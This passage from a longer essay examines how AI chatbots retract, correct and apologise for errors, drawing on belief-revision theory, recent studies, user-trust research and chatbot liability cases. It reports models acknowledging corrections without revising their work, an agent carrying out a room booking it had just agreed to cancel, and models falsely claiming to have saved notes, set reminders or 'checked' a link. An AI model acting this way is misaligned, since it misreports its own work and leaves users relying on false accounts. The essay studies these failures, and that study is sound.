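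Nearly all the failed confessions were due to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Similarly, Yang and Jia's models seldom took back wrong answers they rated as correct. Training a model to admit the errors it detects doesn't by itself make it detect more of them.

A successful confession accurately describes an answer but doesn't withdraw it. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The chef's letter still has the wrong sentence lengths and the false counts, and if only the developer reads the confession, the user will keep relying on those counts. It is much as if Ana told the museum's director that she had given Ben the wrong hours but didn't tell Ben, who then made the trip.

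## Does the correction reach the claims and actions that rested on the error?

Ben is planning a trip with a budget of 1,000 euros. A chatbot tells him that his hotel costs 120 a night, so five nights will cost 600. That leaves 400, and the chatbot recommends a flight for 380. Ben then finds on the hotel's website that the rate is 150. The chatbot replies, "I was wrong, it is 150 a night," but still recommends the flight.

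Five nights at 150 cost 750, which leaves 250, so Ben can't afford the flight. The chatbot has corrected one sentence but kept the advice that depended on it. A speaker is committed to what follows from her assertions, so if the chatbot accepts the new rate, it should also change the total, the amount left over and the recommendation.

### What goes when the rate goes

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of how a rational person should change her beliefs in 1985. The theory, known as AGM after their initials, represents her beliefs as a set $K$ that contains everything that follows logically from its members. She can change it in three ways:

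- *Expansion*, $K + p$: she adds $p$ and whatever follows from it together with her other beliefs.
- *Contraction*, $K \div p$: she gives up $p$ and puts nothing in its place.
- *Revision*, $K * p$: she adds $p$ and gives up enough of her other beliefs to stay consistent.

If we let $K$ stand for the claims a speaker is committed to, instead of her beliefs, then contraction corresponds to a retraction and revision to a correction. Revision combines the other two operations:

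$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that the rate is 150, the chatbot must first give up whatever rules out 150, then add the new rate.

Contraction requires removing a claim and enough of the others that it no longer follows from what remains. If the chatbot drops "the rate is 120" but still holds that five nights cost 600, then 120 follows again by division. It has to give up either the total or the number of nights. In AGM, that choice depends on how firmly the reasoner holds each claim. Ben has already booked five days off work, so the chatbot should give up the total.

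AGM also requires the reasoner to give up no more than she has to. If the chatbot takes back the 120 without learning the real rate, AGM's rules allow it to go on holding that the flight fits the budget, even though the 120 was its only reason for thinking so. The flight fits at any room rate up to 124 a night, so "the flight fits" doesn't imply that the rate is 120. Once the chatbot learns that the rate is 150, it has to give up that claim too, because the hotel and flight together would cost 1,130.

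A *truth maintenance system* handles this by recording the reasons for each claim. In the version the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, each claim has one or more justifications, which list what it rests on. A claim is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a claim goes out, the system looks up every claim that relied on it, then every claim that relied on those, and so on. For Ben's trip, the record might look like this.

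| Claim | What it rests on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The room costs 120 a night | The chatbot's first answer | Withdrawn; it costs 150 |
| Five nights cost 600 | The rate and the number of nights | Withdrawn; they cost 750 |
| 400 is left | The hotel total and the budget | Withdrawn; 250 is left |
| The flight fits the budget | The amount left and the fare | Withdrawn; it doesn't fit |
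| Ben should book the flight | The flight fitting the budget | Withdrawn |
| The flight costs 380 | The airline's website | Unchanged |
| The hotel is near the station | A map | Unchanged |

Throwing out the whole plan would also be a mistake, since Ben's correction gives the chatbot no reason to doubt the fare or the map. And if Ben's employer had offered to pay for the flight, the chatbot would be right to keep the claim "Ben can afford the flight", because it would have a second justification.

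Doyle's justifications can also require another claim to be out, which handles Schaefer's example of Tweety. The first justification for "Tweety can fly" requires "Tweety is a penguin" to be out, and the jetpack provides a second justification.

### Corrections that stop at one sentence

A chatbot has no such record unless a developer adds one. It has the text of the conversation, where the 600, the 400 and the recommendation remain after the correction and can still influence the next reply. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced roughly 70% to 90% of models' errors in long conversations to their own earlier responses, carried forward without checking.

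Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied what remains of an early mistake after a user corrects it. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this is a board meeting and writes for the board. When the user explains that engineers are meeting to find out why a product launch failed, the assistant adds root causes, but the memo still reads as if it were written for the board.

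Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks that began with an ambiguous request. When the clarification came after the request instead of at the start, Pro's success rate fell from 50.0% to 42.8% and Flash's from 55.4% to 45.7%. Coding was affected most, with a score of 0.256 for traces of the abandoned interpretation, compared with 0.125 for writing. They suggest that an early assumption in a program ends up in its data formats and order of steps, where it is harder to remove than a phrase in a memo.

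They also compared how often the models acknowledged a correction with how often they revised the work. In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised the work in 86.4% of cases, so in at least 7% of cases they acknowledged the correction without acting on it. In writing, the models acknowledged 84.0% of corrections and revised the work in 94.3% of cases, so they sometimes acted on a correction without acknowledging it. Acknowledgement is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has revised its work.

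In a small further test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. The traces of the old reading disappeared, and the success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. Ben could likewise ask the chatbot to redo the whole budget with a rate of 150.

These users were correcting a misreading of their request, whereas Ben is correcting a false statement. The study also covers only one family of models, which is no longer current, and used one of those models as the judge.

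In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) tested something closer to contraction. A model answered a logic question from a list of premises, then answered it again after a small edit to the list. Suppose the premises are that the museum opens on public holidays and that next Monday is a public holiday. The model should conclude that the museum is open next Monday. If the edit deletes the second premise, the right answer becomes "uncertain".

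Qwen3-1.7B always revised its answer correctly when an edit added a premise that supported the conclusion, but never when an edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. The larger Qwen3-4B also failed every case of removed support, while Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, got two-thirds of them right. The smallest model answered "uncertain" to everything, which made it appear to do well on removed support.

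Dhanda used only 20 or 30 cases per model, so each type of edit had just a handful, and the models were much smaller than frontier models. Still, the pattern makes sense. When Ben supplies the rate of 150, the chatbot has a new number to work with. If he had said only that the 120 came from an old brochure, the chatbot would have had to notice that its total no longer had any support, without being given a new rate.

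### Keeping a record of what depends on what

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes something like a truth maintenance system for language models. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and labels what the message does, such as reporting an observation, supporting a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a *dependency map*, which records what each claim rests on and whether the claim still stands. Before a chatbot's next statement goes out, the program can trace the statement's support through the map and flag the statement if any claim it rests on has been abandoned.

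The map also shows what a retraction affects. If $\text{Dep}(a)$ is the set of claims that the map lists as support for $a$, then the claims that rest directly on $b$ are

$$\text{Affected}(b) = \{a : b \in \text{Dep}(a)\}$$

For the rate of 120, a single step finds only the total of 600. The program then looks for claims that rest on the total, and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. This adds the 400, the flight and the recommendation. A single step found exactly the right claims in 13 of 64 test scenarios, and the repeated search did so in all 64.

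GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did nearly as well when He and colleagues asked it which steps depended on the withdrawn one. It got all 64 scenarios right when given only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when it had to find the chain in a much longer text. So a model may be able to work out what a correction affects but not do so during a conversation, where nobody asks it to.

Without the map, GPT-4o often lost track as revisions accumulated. In one test, each scenario had a conclusion and a set of premises that were edited seven times, and the model had to say after each edit whether the conclusion held. GPT-4o got the first two answers right in 48% of scenarios and all seven right in only 16%. When it could see the premises that the map linked to the conclusion, these figures rose to 63% and 35%.

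Another test fed the models a long stream of facts, more than a third of which later facts replaced. With an ordinary search over the stream, GPT-4o answered 95% of questions about a single current fact, but only 13% of questions that required it to link several facts. With the dependency map, it answered 98% and 74%. The first kind of question is like asking what the room costs now, and the second is like asking whether the flight fits. (Some of the difference may come from the search, which can miss a fact in the middle of a chain.)

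In these tests, the benchmarks supplied the changes to the program in a tidy form. When the Interpreter had to extract them from raw text, accuracy in the seven-edit test changed by at most a little over two percentage points. The benefit was smaller in long, open-ended conversations. On questions that depended on a revised premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with an ordinary search. On other questions, the map made no detectable difference.

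The map contains only the dependencies written into it. If the chatbot recommends the flight without mentioning the budget, the Interpreter may not record that the recommendation rests on the hotel's rate. The map can also withdraw too much, because a claim with two independent supports survives losing one only if the map lists them as separate arguments. The program flags a statement but doesn't repair it, so someone or something else has to decide what to say instead.

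### Acting on a cancelled promise

If a chatbot gives Ben bad advice, he has a chance to notice before he pays, but an AI agent, which can use software to carry out tasks, might book the flight itself. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case, in which an agent promises to do something, accepts that the promise is cancelled, and then does it anyway.

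Wei and colleagues scripted office chats in which Alice asks an assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. Later, someone cancels. After some unrelated messages, a notice arrives that the agenda is final, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't. The researchers varied who cancelled and how. By default, only Alice or a person she has named can release the assistant from its promise, regardless of anyone else's rank.

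The smaller models often carried out promises that Alice had cancelled herself. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs. In one run, it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," then booked the room a few messages later. It had acknowledged the cancellation but didn't follow it when the notice arrived. Letting models reason before answering helped. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out properly cancelled promises fell from 67% to 33%.

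Larger models rarely made this mistake, but they let the wrong people cancel promises. When a colleague with no authority to cancel told them directly not to go ahead, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. This resembles capitulation, except that the models gave up a promise rather than a claim. A paragraph explaining who may cancel a request largely fixed the problem for these two models, which then checked with Alice instead. It didn't stop the smaller models from acting on promises she had cancelled.

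Wei and colleagues then gave the models different kinds of reminder. With a note saying that the promise was open and owed to Alice, Gemma 4 12B carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%. The note still described the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate dropped to 32%.

The models did better still when they kept the record themselves. With a ledger of its promises that it could update, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6% of cancelled promises. However, without the rule about who may cancel, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, and then tended to follow them. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the rule alone and 83% with both the rule and the ledger.

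The study looked at promises rather than factual claims, and its office was artificial. But it separates two abilities that a correction also needs. The chatbot must recognise which objections should change the plan, and it must still be working from the changed plan when it books.

### What models do after they apologise

An apology often suggests that the speaker will act differently. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared apologies with later conduct in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the study's standard version, players got 2 penalty points each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got none and the other got 10.

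Four models took part, each playing against a copy of itself. The researchers told both players what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Each player decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. The study has 8,640 such records. In 480 of them, a player that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points as compensation.

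The table shows what happened when a model learned that it had defected against a player who cooperated. The first column of results comes from games without compensation, and the others come from games where the model could pay it.

| Model | Cooperated next after apologising | Paid compensation | Cooperated next after paying | Other player cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 games | 36% | 43% |
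| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 games | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 games | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 games | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised for defecting and then cooperated. They so rarely defected without apologising that it is hard to tell whether the apology affected what they did next. When no compensation was on offer, Claude cooperated 73% of the time after apologising and 41% of the time when it hadn't apologised.

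When both players had defected in the previous round, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised. It cooperated in 49% of games where it apologised and 94% of games where it didn't. It also apologised when the other player had defected and it had done nothing wrong. In the 30 such games where the players knew only about the latest round, both players apologised and then defected.

People tend to take an apology more seriously when the speaker gives something up to make it, but payment was not a reliable sign of later cooperation here either. Mistral paid every time it had defected, yet after taking advantage of a cooperative player it went on to cooperate in only 60% of games. Both players cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which Claude paid, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying. These numbers are too small to show that paying made Claude less cooperative,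 but they don't support the idea that its paid apologies were more trustworthy.

Players sometimes didn't do what they had promised in their messages. In one game, Claude proposed that both players choose Option B, the cooperative move, and then chose Option A. In another, though, it proposed that they "cooperate" by both choosing Option A. It had apparently mixed up the options, so some of the mismatches between words and actions may be due to confusion rather than broken promises.

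The models chose whether to apologise and pay, so the study can't show that an apology changed what they did next. The models also hadn't made the moves they apologised for. The researchers had attributed those moves to them, as a developer does when prefilling a model's answer. Every game ended after one more move, so a model that cooperated once might have defected in the next round.

### How long a correction lasts

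Suppose the chatbot redoes Ben's whole budget correctly. How far the correction reaches after that depends on where it is stored.

| Where the correction is | Ben's current conversation | Ben's next conversation | Conversations with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the context | Can affect later replies | No effect | No effect |
| In stored notes about Ben | Can affect later replies | Can affect replies if the software retrieves the note | Normally no effect |
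| In the weights, after retraining | No effect unless the developer switches models midway | Can affect replies | Can affect replies |

A new conversation drops the correction but keeps the weights that helped to produce the mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 quiz questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and got wrong again when asked to reconsider. Further asking had corrected only three of the answers by the tenth turn, and asking the questions in a new chat corrected none. But when someone supplied the right answer in the conversation, the model then answered correctly in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

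A memory made of stored notes can preserve errors as well as corrections. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into one reply in conversations with two small models and followed its effects over the next 12 turns. They kept only the cases where the memory software had stored the error.

At first, the error appeared in well over half of the models' ordinary replies. By the twelfth turn, it appeared in only about 4% to 7% more replies than in otherwise similar conversations without the error. But it lasted longer in the stored notes, and the models often repeated it when asked about it directly. A user who saw only the ordinary replies might think the error was gone.

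Xiao and colleagues also tested repairs on one of the models, three turns after the error. Restoring the conversation to what it would have been without the error removed 27.5% of the remaining effect. Restoring the stored notes removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. An apology does less than any of these repairs because it adds a sentence to the conversation and leaves the original error in place. Whether it changes the notes depends on the memory software. When the software kept each exchange as a separate note, the error stayed in memory throughout.

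If the chatbot has saved the note "Ben's hotel costs 120 a night", its apology may not help Ben when he plans his next trip. He needs the chatbot to correct the note.

Only retraining could change what the chatbot tells everybody, and an apology doesn't trigger retraining. The developer decides which conversations to train on, if any, and a single exchange about a hotel might make no noticeable difference. For something like a room rate, which changes with the season, having the chatbot look up the current price each time would be more useful.

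### "I will check in future"

Chatbots sometimes follow an admission of error with a promise to do better. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise *empty* when nothing in an agent's tools or software could carry it out. Unlike a broken promise, an empty one has already failed when the agent makes it.

They gave models 293 requests that invited such promises, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about their own limits, failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies, and in another 8.7% they claimed to have already done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate was highest for requests to remember something, at 82.0%.

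Tang and colleagues estimate that the models failed in at least 31.5% of replies overall, after allowing for harmless replies that their automatic checker wrongly flagged. GPT-6.1 Sol usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted and failed in only 4.4%, although the same model was also the judge. None of the requests followed a mistake, so the study doesn't measure how often models make empty promises when they apologise.

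Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote to them and remembered nothing from past conversations cut their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. Once they had a memory, the models said in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference when they hadn't used the tool for saving it.

What the chatbot can promise Ben by saying "I will check in future" therefore depends on its set-up. Within the same conversation, it could keep the promise, because the sentence stays in its context. If Ben asks about a second hotel, the chatbot can look up the rate before answering, if it has a way to do so. If it has a memory that lasts between conversations, it could also save a note to check hotel prices, and Ben could ask to see the note. Without such a memory, it can truthfully offer to check only for the rest of this conversation, and Ben will have to ask again when he starts a new one.

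## Who loses credibility when a model is wrong?

When Ana gets the museum's opening hours wrong, Ben trusts her a little less about museums. Ana also has reason to be more careful, so next time she might say "I think it's open, but check first", or look at the website before she answers.

When a chatbot makes the mistake, these effects can fall on different parties. The user may trust the chatbot less while it keeps answering as confidently as before, and a company that didn't know about the conversation may have to pay for the error.

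### Does the chatbot become more careful?

Within one conversation, a chatbot could do what Ana does, since its mistake and its apology are both in the context. To test whether it does, researchers could wait until a model admits an error, ask it related questions, and compare its answers with those from a similar conversation without the error. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for stated confidence or for how often the model hedges or checks, though a few experiments come close.

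In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs in a row. For each job, a model estimated its chance of success and then decided whether to accept. It earned a dollar for each job it did correctly and lost a dollar for each one it got wrong. The researchers picked jobs that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do, and they left the earlier jobs and their results in the context.

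A model that learned from its results should have been estimating about 50% on average by the end, but every model was still above that at the ninth job. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only a little, but by the fifth job it was accepting about half of the offers, as a model with perfect foresight would. It had become more cautious about taking jobs, but no better at telling which ones it could do. Measuring only stated confidence would have missed most of this change.

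The models didn't have to admit anything in this experiment, because the software notified them when they had failed. They also ran without hidden step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may behave differently.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025) compared models with people in a drawing game. After a short practice round, players predicted their scores. They then guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted, without learning the answers, and estimated their scores again.

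| Player | Right guesses out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's predictions missed their real scores by an average of 3.0 sketches, and their estimates afterward missed by 2.4. Both models' estimates of their own scores became less accurate. Gemini got fewer than one sketch right on average, then estimated that it had got more than 14 right. These models date from 2024, though, and people didn't always improve either. In a later trivia game, people's estimates were no more accurate after playing than before.

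A model can also lower its confidence without becoming a better judge of its answers. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on pairs of words. The user had supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model had come up with it in others. Later the model had to say who had supplied each second word. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, the models stated somewhat lower confidence, but that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

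A model's confidence might drop after an apology for reasons unrelated to the apology. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B stated lower confidence as the user kept talking, whether its accuracy was flat or rising. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three newer models over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant overall change. A fair test would therefore need a comparison conversation of the same length without an apology.

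Criticism can leave a model more overconfident. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by a wider margin after users sent critical follow-up messages.

Past mistakes may also lead to new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models doing long tasks made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context. Telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older information. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier work found that the effect disappears when models reason before answering. A model that doesn't reason first may do better with its mistakes removed from the context, whereas we expect Ana to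 improve by remembering hers.

Models can improve from their mistakes if somebody scores them. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model answers questions and states its confidence in each answer. It is then scored under a rule that gives it the best expected score for stating the probability it actually believes. With these results in the context, its confidence on later questions matched its accuracy better, and its accuracy improved too. An apology gives the model much less information, since it shows at most that one answer was wrong, not how confident the model should have been.

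### How users keep score

Users can trust a chatbot less whether or not it becomes less confident. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

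When participants saw the right answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case.

Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first and to stop only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This resembles Brandom's default entitlement, except that the effective challenge had to come from outside the conversation. Talking to a consistently wrong assistant for up to five minutes at a time wasn't enough to show participants that it was wrong.

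In a separate experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers more (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. But a good record helped one-line hints about as much as conversations. Perhaps participants were learning how reliable a signal was, as they might with a thermometer, without holding anybody to account. The assistants also argued for wrong answers because they were instructed to, so the experiments don't show how people respond when an assistant makes an ordinary mistake and then apologizes.

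A chatbot's apologies don't reliably provide the missing feedback. Studies by Alnasser and colleagues and by Yang and Jia found that chatbots often apologise for right answers and stand by wrong ones. If Ben lowers his trust each time the chatbot apologises, he may mostly be counting his own objections rather than its errors.

Whether an apology should restore some of his trust depends on what it predicts about later answers. It should do so only if

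$$P(\text{next answer right} \mid \text{error and apology}) > P(\text{next answer right} \mid \text{error without apology})$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the apology gives Ben no reason to rely on the next answer, though he may still find the apology hard to ignore.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied which apologies people prefer. Their 162 participants watched a fictional user, Alice, catch a chatbot in three kinds of error: a wrong reservation time, an invented journal article, and career advice based on a gender stereotype. They then chose between two apologies at a time, drawn from three styles. A *rote* apology said only "I'm sorry". An *explanatory* one added a cause, such as a missed difference in time zones, and an *empathic* one dwelt on the trouble the error might cause. The correction that followed was the same for all three.

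People liked explanatory apologies best overall and for the wrong reservation time. They preferred empathic apologies for the stereotyped advice, partly because some saw the explanation, which blamed the chatbot's training data, as an excuse. They had no clear preference for the invented article. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only 4.5% said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

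People may prefer a chatbot that apologises without relying on it afterwards. The study also included only errors that the chatbot successfully repaired, so it doesn't show how people react when an apology comes with another wrong answer. Ashktorab and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people liked robots that apologised and were more willing to use them again, and thought a robot more capable if it also offered a plan to fix the problem. People can form these impressions even if the robot doesn't improve.

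Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article. This seems sensible, because a chatbot that invents one source may well invent another, while a missed time zone is little evidence about its other answers.

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants how much control and responsibility chatbots have over what they do. The average answer was 2.53 on a seven-point scale. Asked to explain, 39% said chatbots are just programs and 31% pointed to the people behind them. Participants had views about how a chatbot ought to apologise, although most didn't consider it responsible.

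Real users show the same mixed attitude. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Nijmegen, examined 24 conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In each, the user kept returning to an obvious error, which makes these users more persistent than most. Erdal describes four ways in which they held the chatbot to account:

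- They contradicted it with something they knew.
- They tested it with a question whose answer they already had.
- They suggested a reason for the error and asked it to confirm, as in "Did you hallucinate?"
- They complained to it.

People might do the second with a gauge they doubt, but complaining makes sense only with somebody who can answer. Erdal calls chatbots *socioinstruments* because users treat them partly as tools and partly as agents who owe an explanation.

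The thesis takes its title from the complaint of a user who asked ChatGPT for a link to a laptop driver page and kept getting wrong ones. ChatGPT apologised and said the link might have changed "since I last checked", but Erdal points out that it had never checked. He calls this *performative accountability*, meaning that when a user treats the model as answerable, it produces text that looks like an explanation, although it has no memory of why it gave the earlier answer.

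A false explanation can also mislead the user about how much less to trust the chatbot. If the link really had changed since the chatbot checked it, the chatbot would have been wrong but not careless, like Ana with the outdated website. If the chatbot made the link up, the user should be much more wary of the next link it gives.

### A clean record for every new user

Suppose Ben stops trusting the chatbot about opening hours after it gets a museum's wrong. That afternoon, Carla asks it about the same museum. She hasn't seen the mistake, so she trusts the chatbot by default and may well get the same wrong answer.

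Ana can't start afresh with each new listener so easily. Ben can warn Carla about her, and Ana will remember the mistake when Carla asks.

A chatbot's mistakes are spread over many people who never meet. Suppose it gets one answer in five wrong, and 1,000 people each ask it three unrelated questions. The chance that a given person receives only right answers is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

So about half of them would have no reason to trust the chatbot less, even if everyone noticed every mistake. Yet it would have given about 600 wrong answers. Someone who had seen all 3,000 answers would have a very good idea of how unreliable it was. Carla can't collect all those answers, though the company may be able to.

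Ben keeps his own score of the model's credibility when he opens a new conversation, but that score may no longer apply. The developer may have replaced the model with a better one under the same name, and Ben would still distrust it. Another company may offer the old model under a different name, and he would trust it again without knowing he had used it before.

Developers can build a record that carries over from one user to the next. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) notes that current language models, unlike people, generally have no built-in way of tracking their past performance. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a system that stores how earlier answers turned out and uses this record to estimate whether its current answer is right, rather than to find a better one. Such a system could be less confident about museums with Carla because of what happened with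 Ben, even though Carla had no reason yet to trust it less.

### The company behind the chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew and applied, and Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem, but Air Canada still didn't pay him.

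Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it told him. Air Canada hadn't explained why he should have trusted one part of its website more than another. The tribunal ordered it to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

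The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary. Two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run a cosmetic treatment company called Aesthetify. Its website chatbot allegedly told people, falsely, that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's law against unfair competition. The court held the doctors responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data behind it, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

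The Canadian tribunal awarded one customer compensation for a past mistake, while the German court ordered the company to keep its chatbot from repeating the false claims to anyone. That order resembles a retraction with a much wider reach than an apology in a chat window.

Both rulings have limits, since the Canadian one comes from a small-claims tribunal and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful. But the Canadian tribunal considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a more careful airline might have had a defence. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and who else was at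 fault.

In both cases the chatbot was also giving information about the company's own business on the company's website, which is very different from a general chatbot telling Ben when a museum opens.

The rulings support an argument that somebody other than the apparent speaker bears the consequences of a chatbot's error. The chatbot produced the false statement about fares, but the airline had to answer for it. Nobody asked the chatbot to justify the statement or tried to make it pay.

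Something similar happens when people pass on a chatbot's claims as their own. Erdal mentions a report on whether to close eight schools in Tromsø, Norway, which cited eleven sources that didn't exist. Its authors admitted relying on ChatGPT, and they, not ChatGPT, faced press scrutiny and formal investigations. Sparrow and Flenady would say this is right, since the authors had vouched for the claims.

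However, the law can hold a company responsible for its chatbot's mistakes without the chatbot losing credibility. Brandom would count damages as an external sanction, like a fine. A ruling against the airline may even give customers more reason to rely on its chatbot, since they now know the airline may have to compensate them if the chatbot is wrong.

A defender of chatbots can reply that a model version has its own reputation. People compare versions by name, complain about their errors and switch to others. They may abandon one version but still trust its developer, for example by going back to the developer's previous model. The loss of credibility is then specific to that version, and it extends to new users who have heard about its errors. This loss also looks like one of Brandom's internal sanctions.

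One objection is that a car model can also get a bad reputation, and nobody thinks the car has lost standing as a speaker. Butlin and Viebahn would also ask whether losing credibility is bad for the AI model version.

Ana can also speak more carefully if she hears that people doubt her. A discredited model version keeps the same weights, so it will answer the next user as confidently as before unless someone changes its instructions or gives it access to its record. The developer reads the complaints and may respond by training a new version. Users may still distrust the new version because of the old one, even if its answers are better.

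A developer could bring the two effects closer together by measuring how often a version is wrong on different subjects and putting the results in its context. The chatbot could then tell Carla, "I get opening hours wrong about one time in five, so check the museum's website." This only helps if somebody keeps measuring and the chatbot uses the figures when it answers.

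## Can a model own a mistake and apologise for it?

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the museum is open on Monday, and he takes the bus there and finds it shut. She can correct the mistake by withdrawing her claim, but Ben has lost a morning and may feel she owes him more. If she apologises, she accepts that the mistake was her fault and that she is accountable to him for it. A chatbot that says "I apologise" seems to accept the same two things.

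### What an apology adds to a retraction

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), used "I apologize" as an example of a *performative*, an utterance that does something rather than describing it. Saying "Ana is running" doesn't make it true that Ana is running, but when Ana says "I apologize" in the right circumstances, she makes it true that she has apologised.

For an apology to go well, the circumstances must be right, and the speaker must be a suitable person to make it. The speaker must also have the thoughts or feelings that an apology calls for, and commits to certain conduct afterwards. Austin calls the act void if the circumstances are wrong. If only the feelings are missing, the speaker has still apologised, though insincerely. So pointing out that a chatbot feels no remorse gives a reason to call its apologies insincere, but doesn't by itself show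 that it makes none.

Austin put "withdraw", "correct" and "revise" in a different class from "apologize". The first three show how a remark fits into an argument or conversation, whereas an apology is a reaction to somebody's conduct. Saying "I was wrong" can withdraw or correct a remark, or it can be an apology, and a model might be able to take back a remark but not apologise.

Nick Smith's *I Was Wrong* (2008) describes the weightiest kind of apology, which he calls *categorical*. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), list its twelve features before arguing that chatbots can't apologise. The table groups these features, with Ana's apology as an example.

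| What the features concern | What a categorical apology does | Ana's apology to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Acknowledges the facts; names the real harms, not just lesser ones; identifies the moral principles at issue; relies on principles the victim shares | "I told you it was open when I was only guessing, and you wasted a morning. I shouldn't pass off a guess as a fact." |
| Ownership | Accepts responsibility; comes from the party who is in fact responsible | "That was my fault," and it was |
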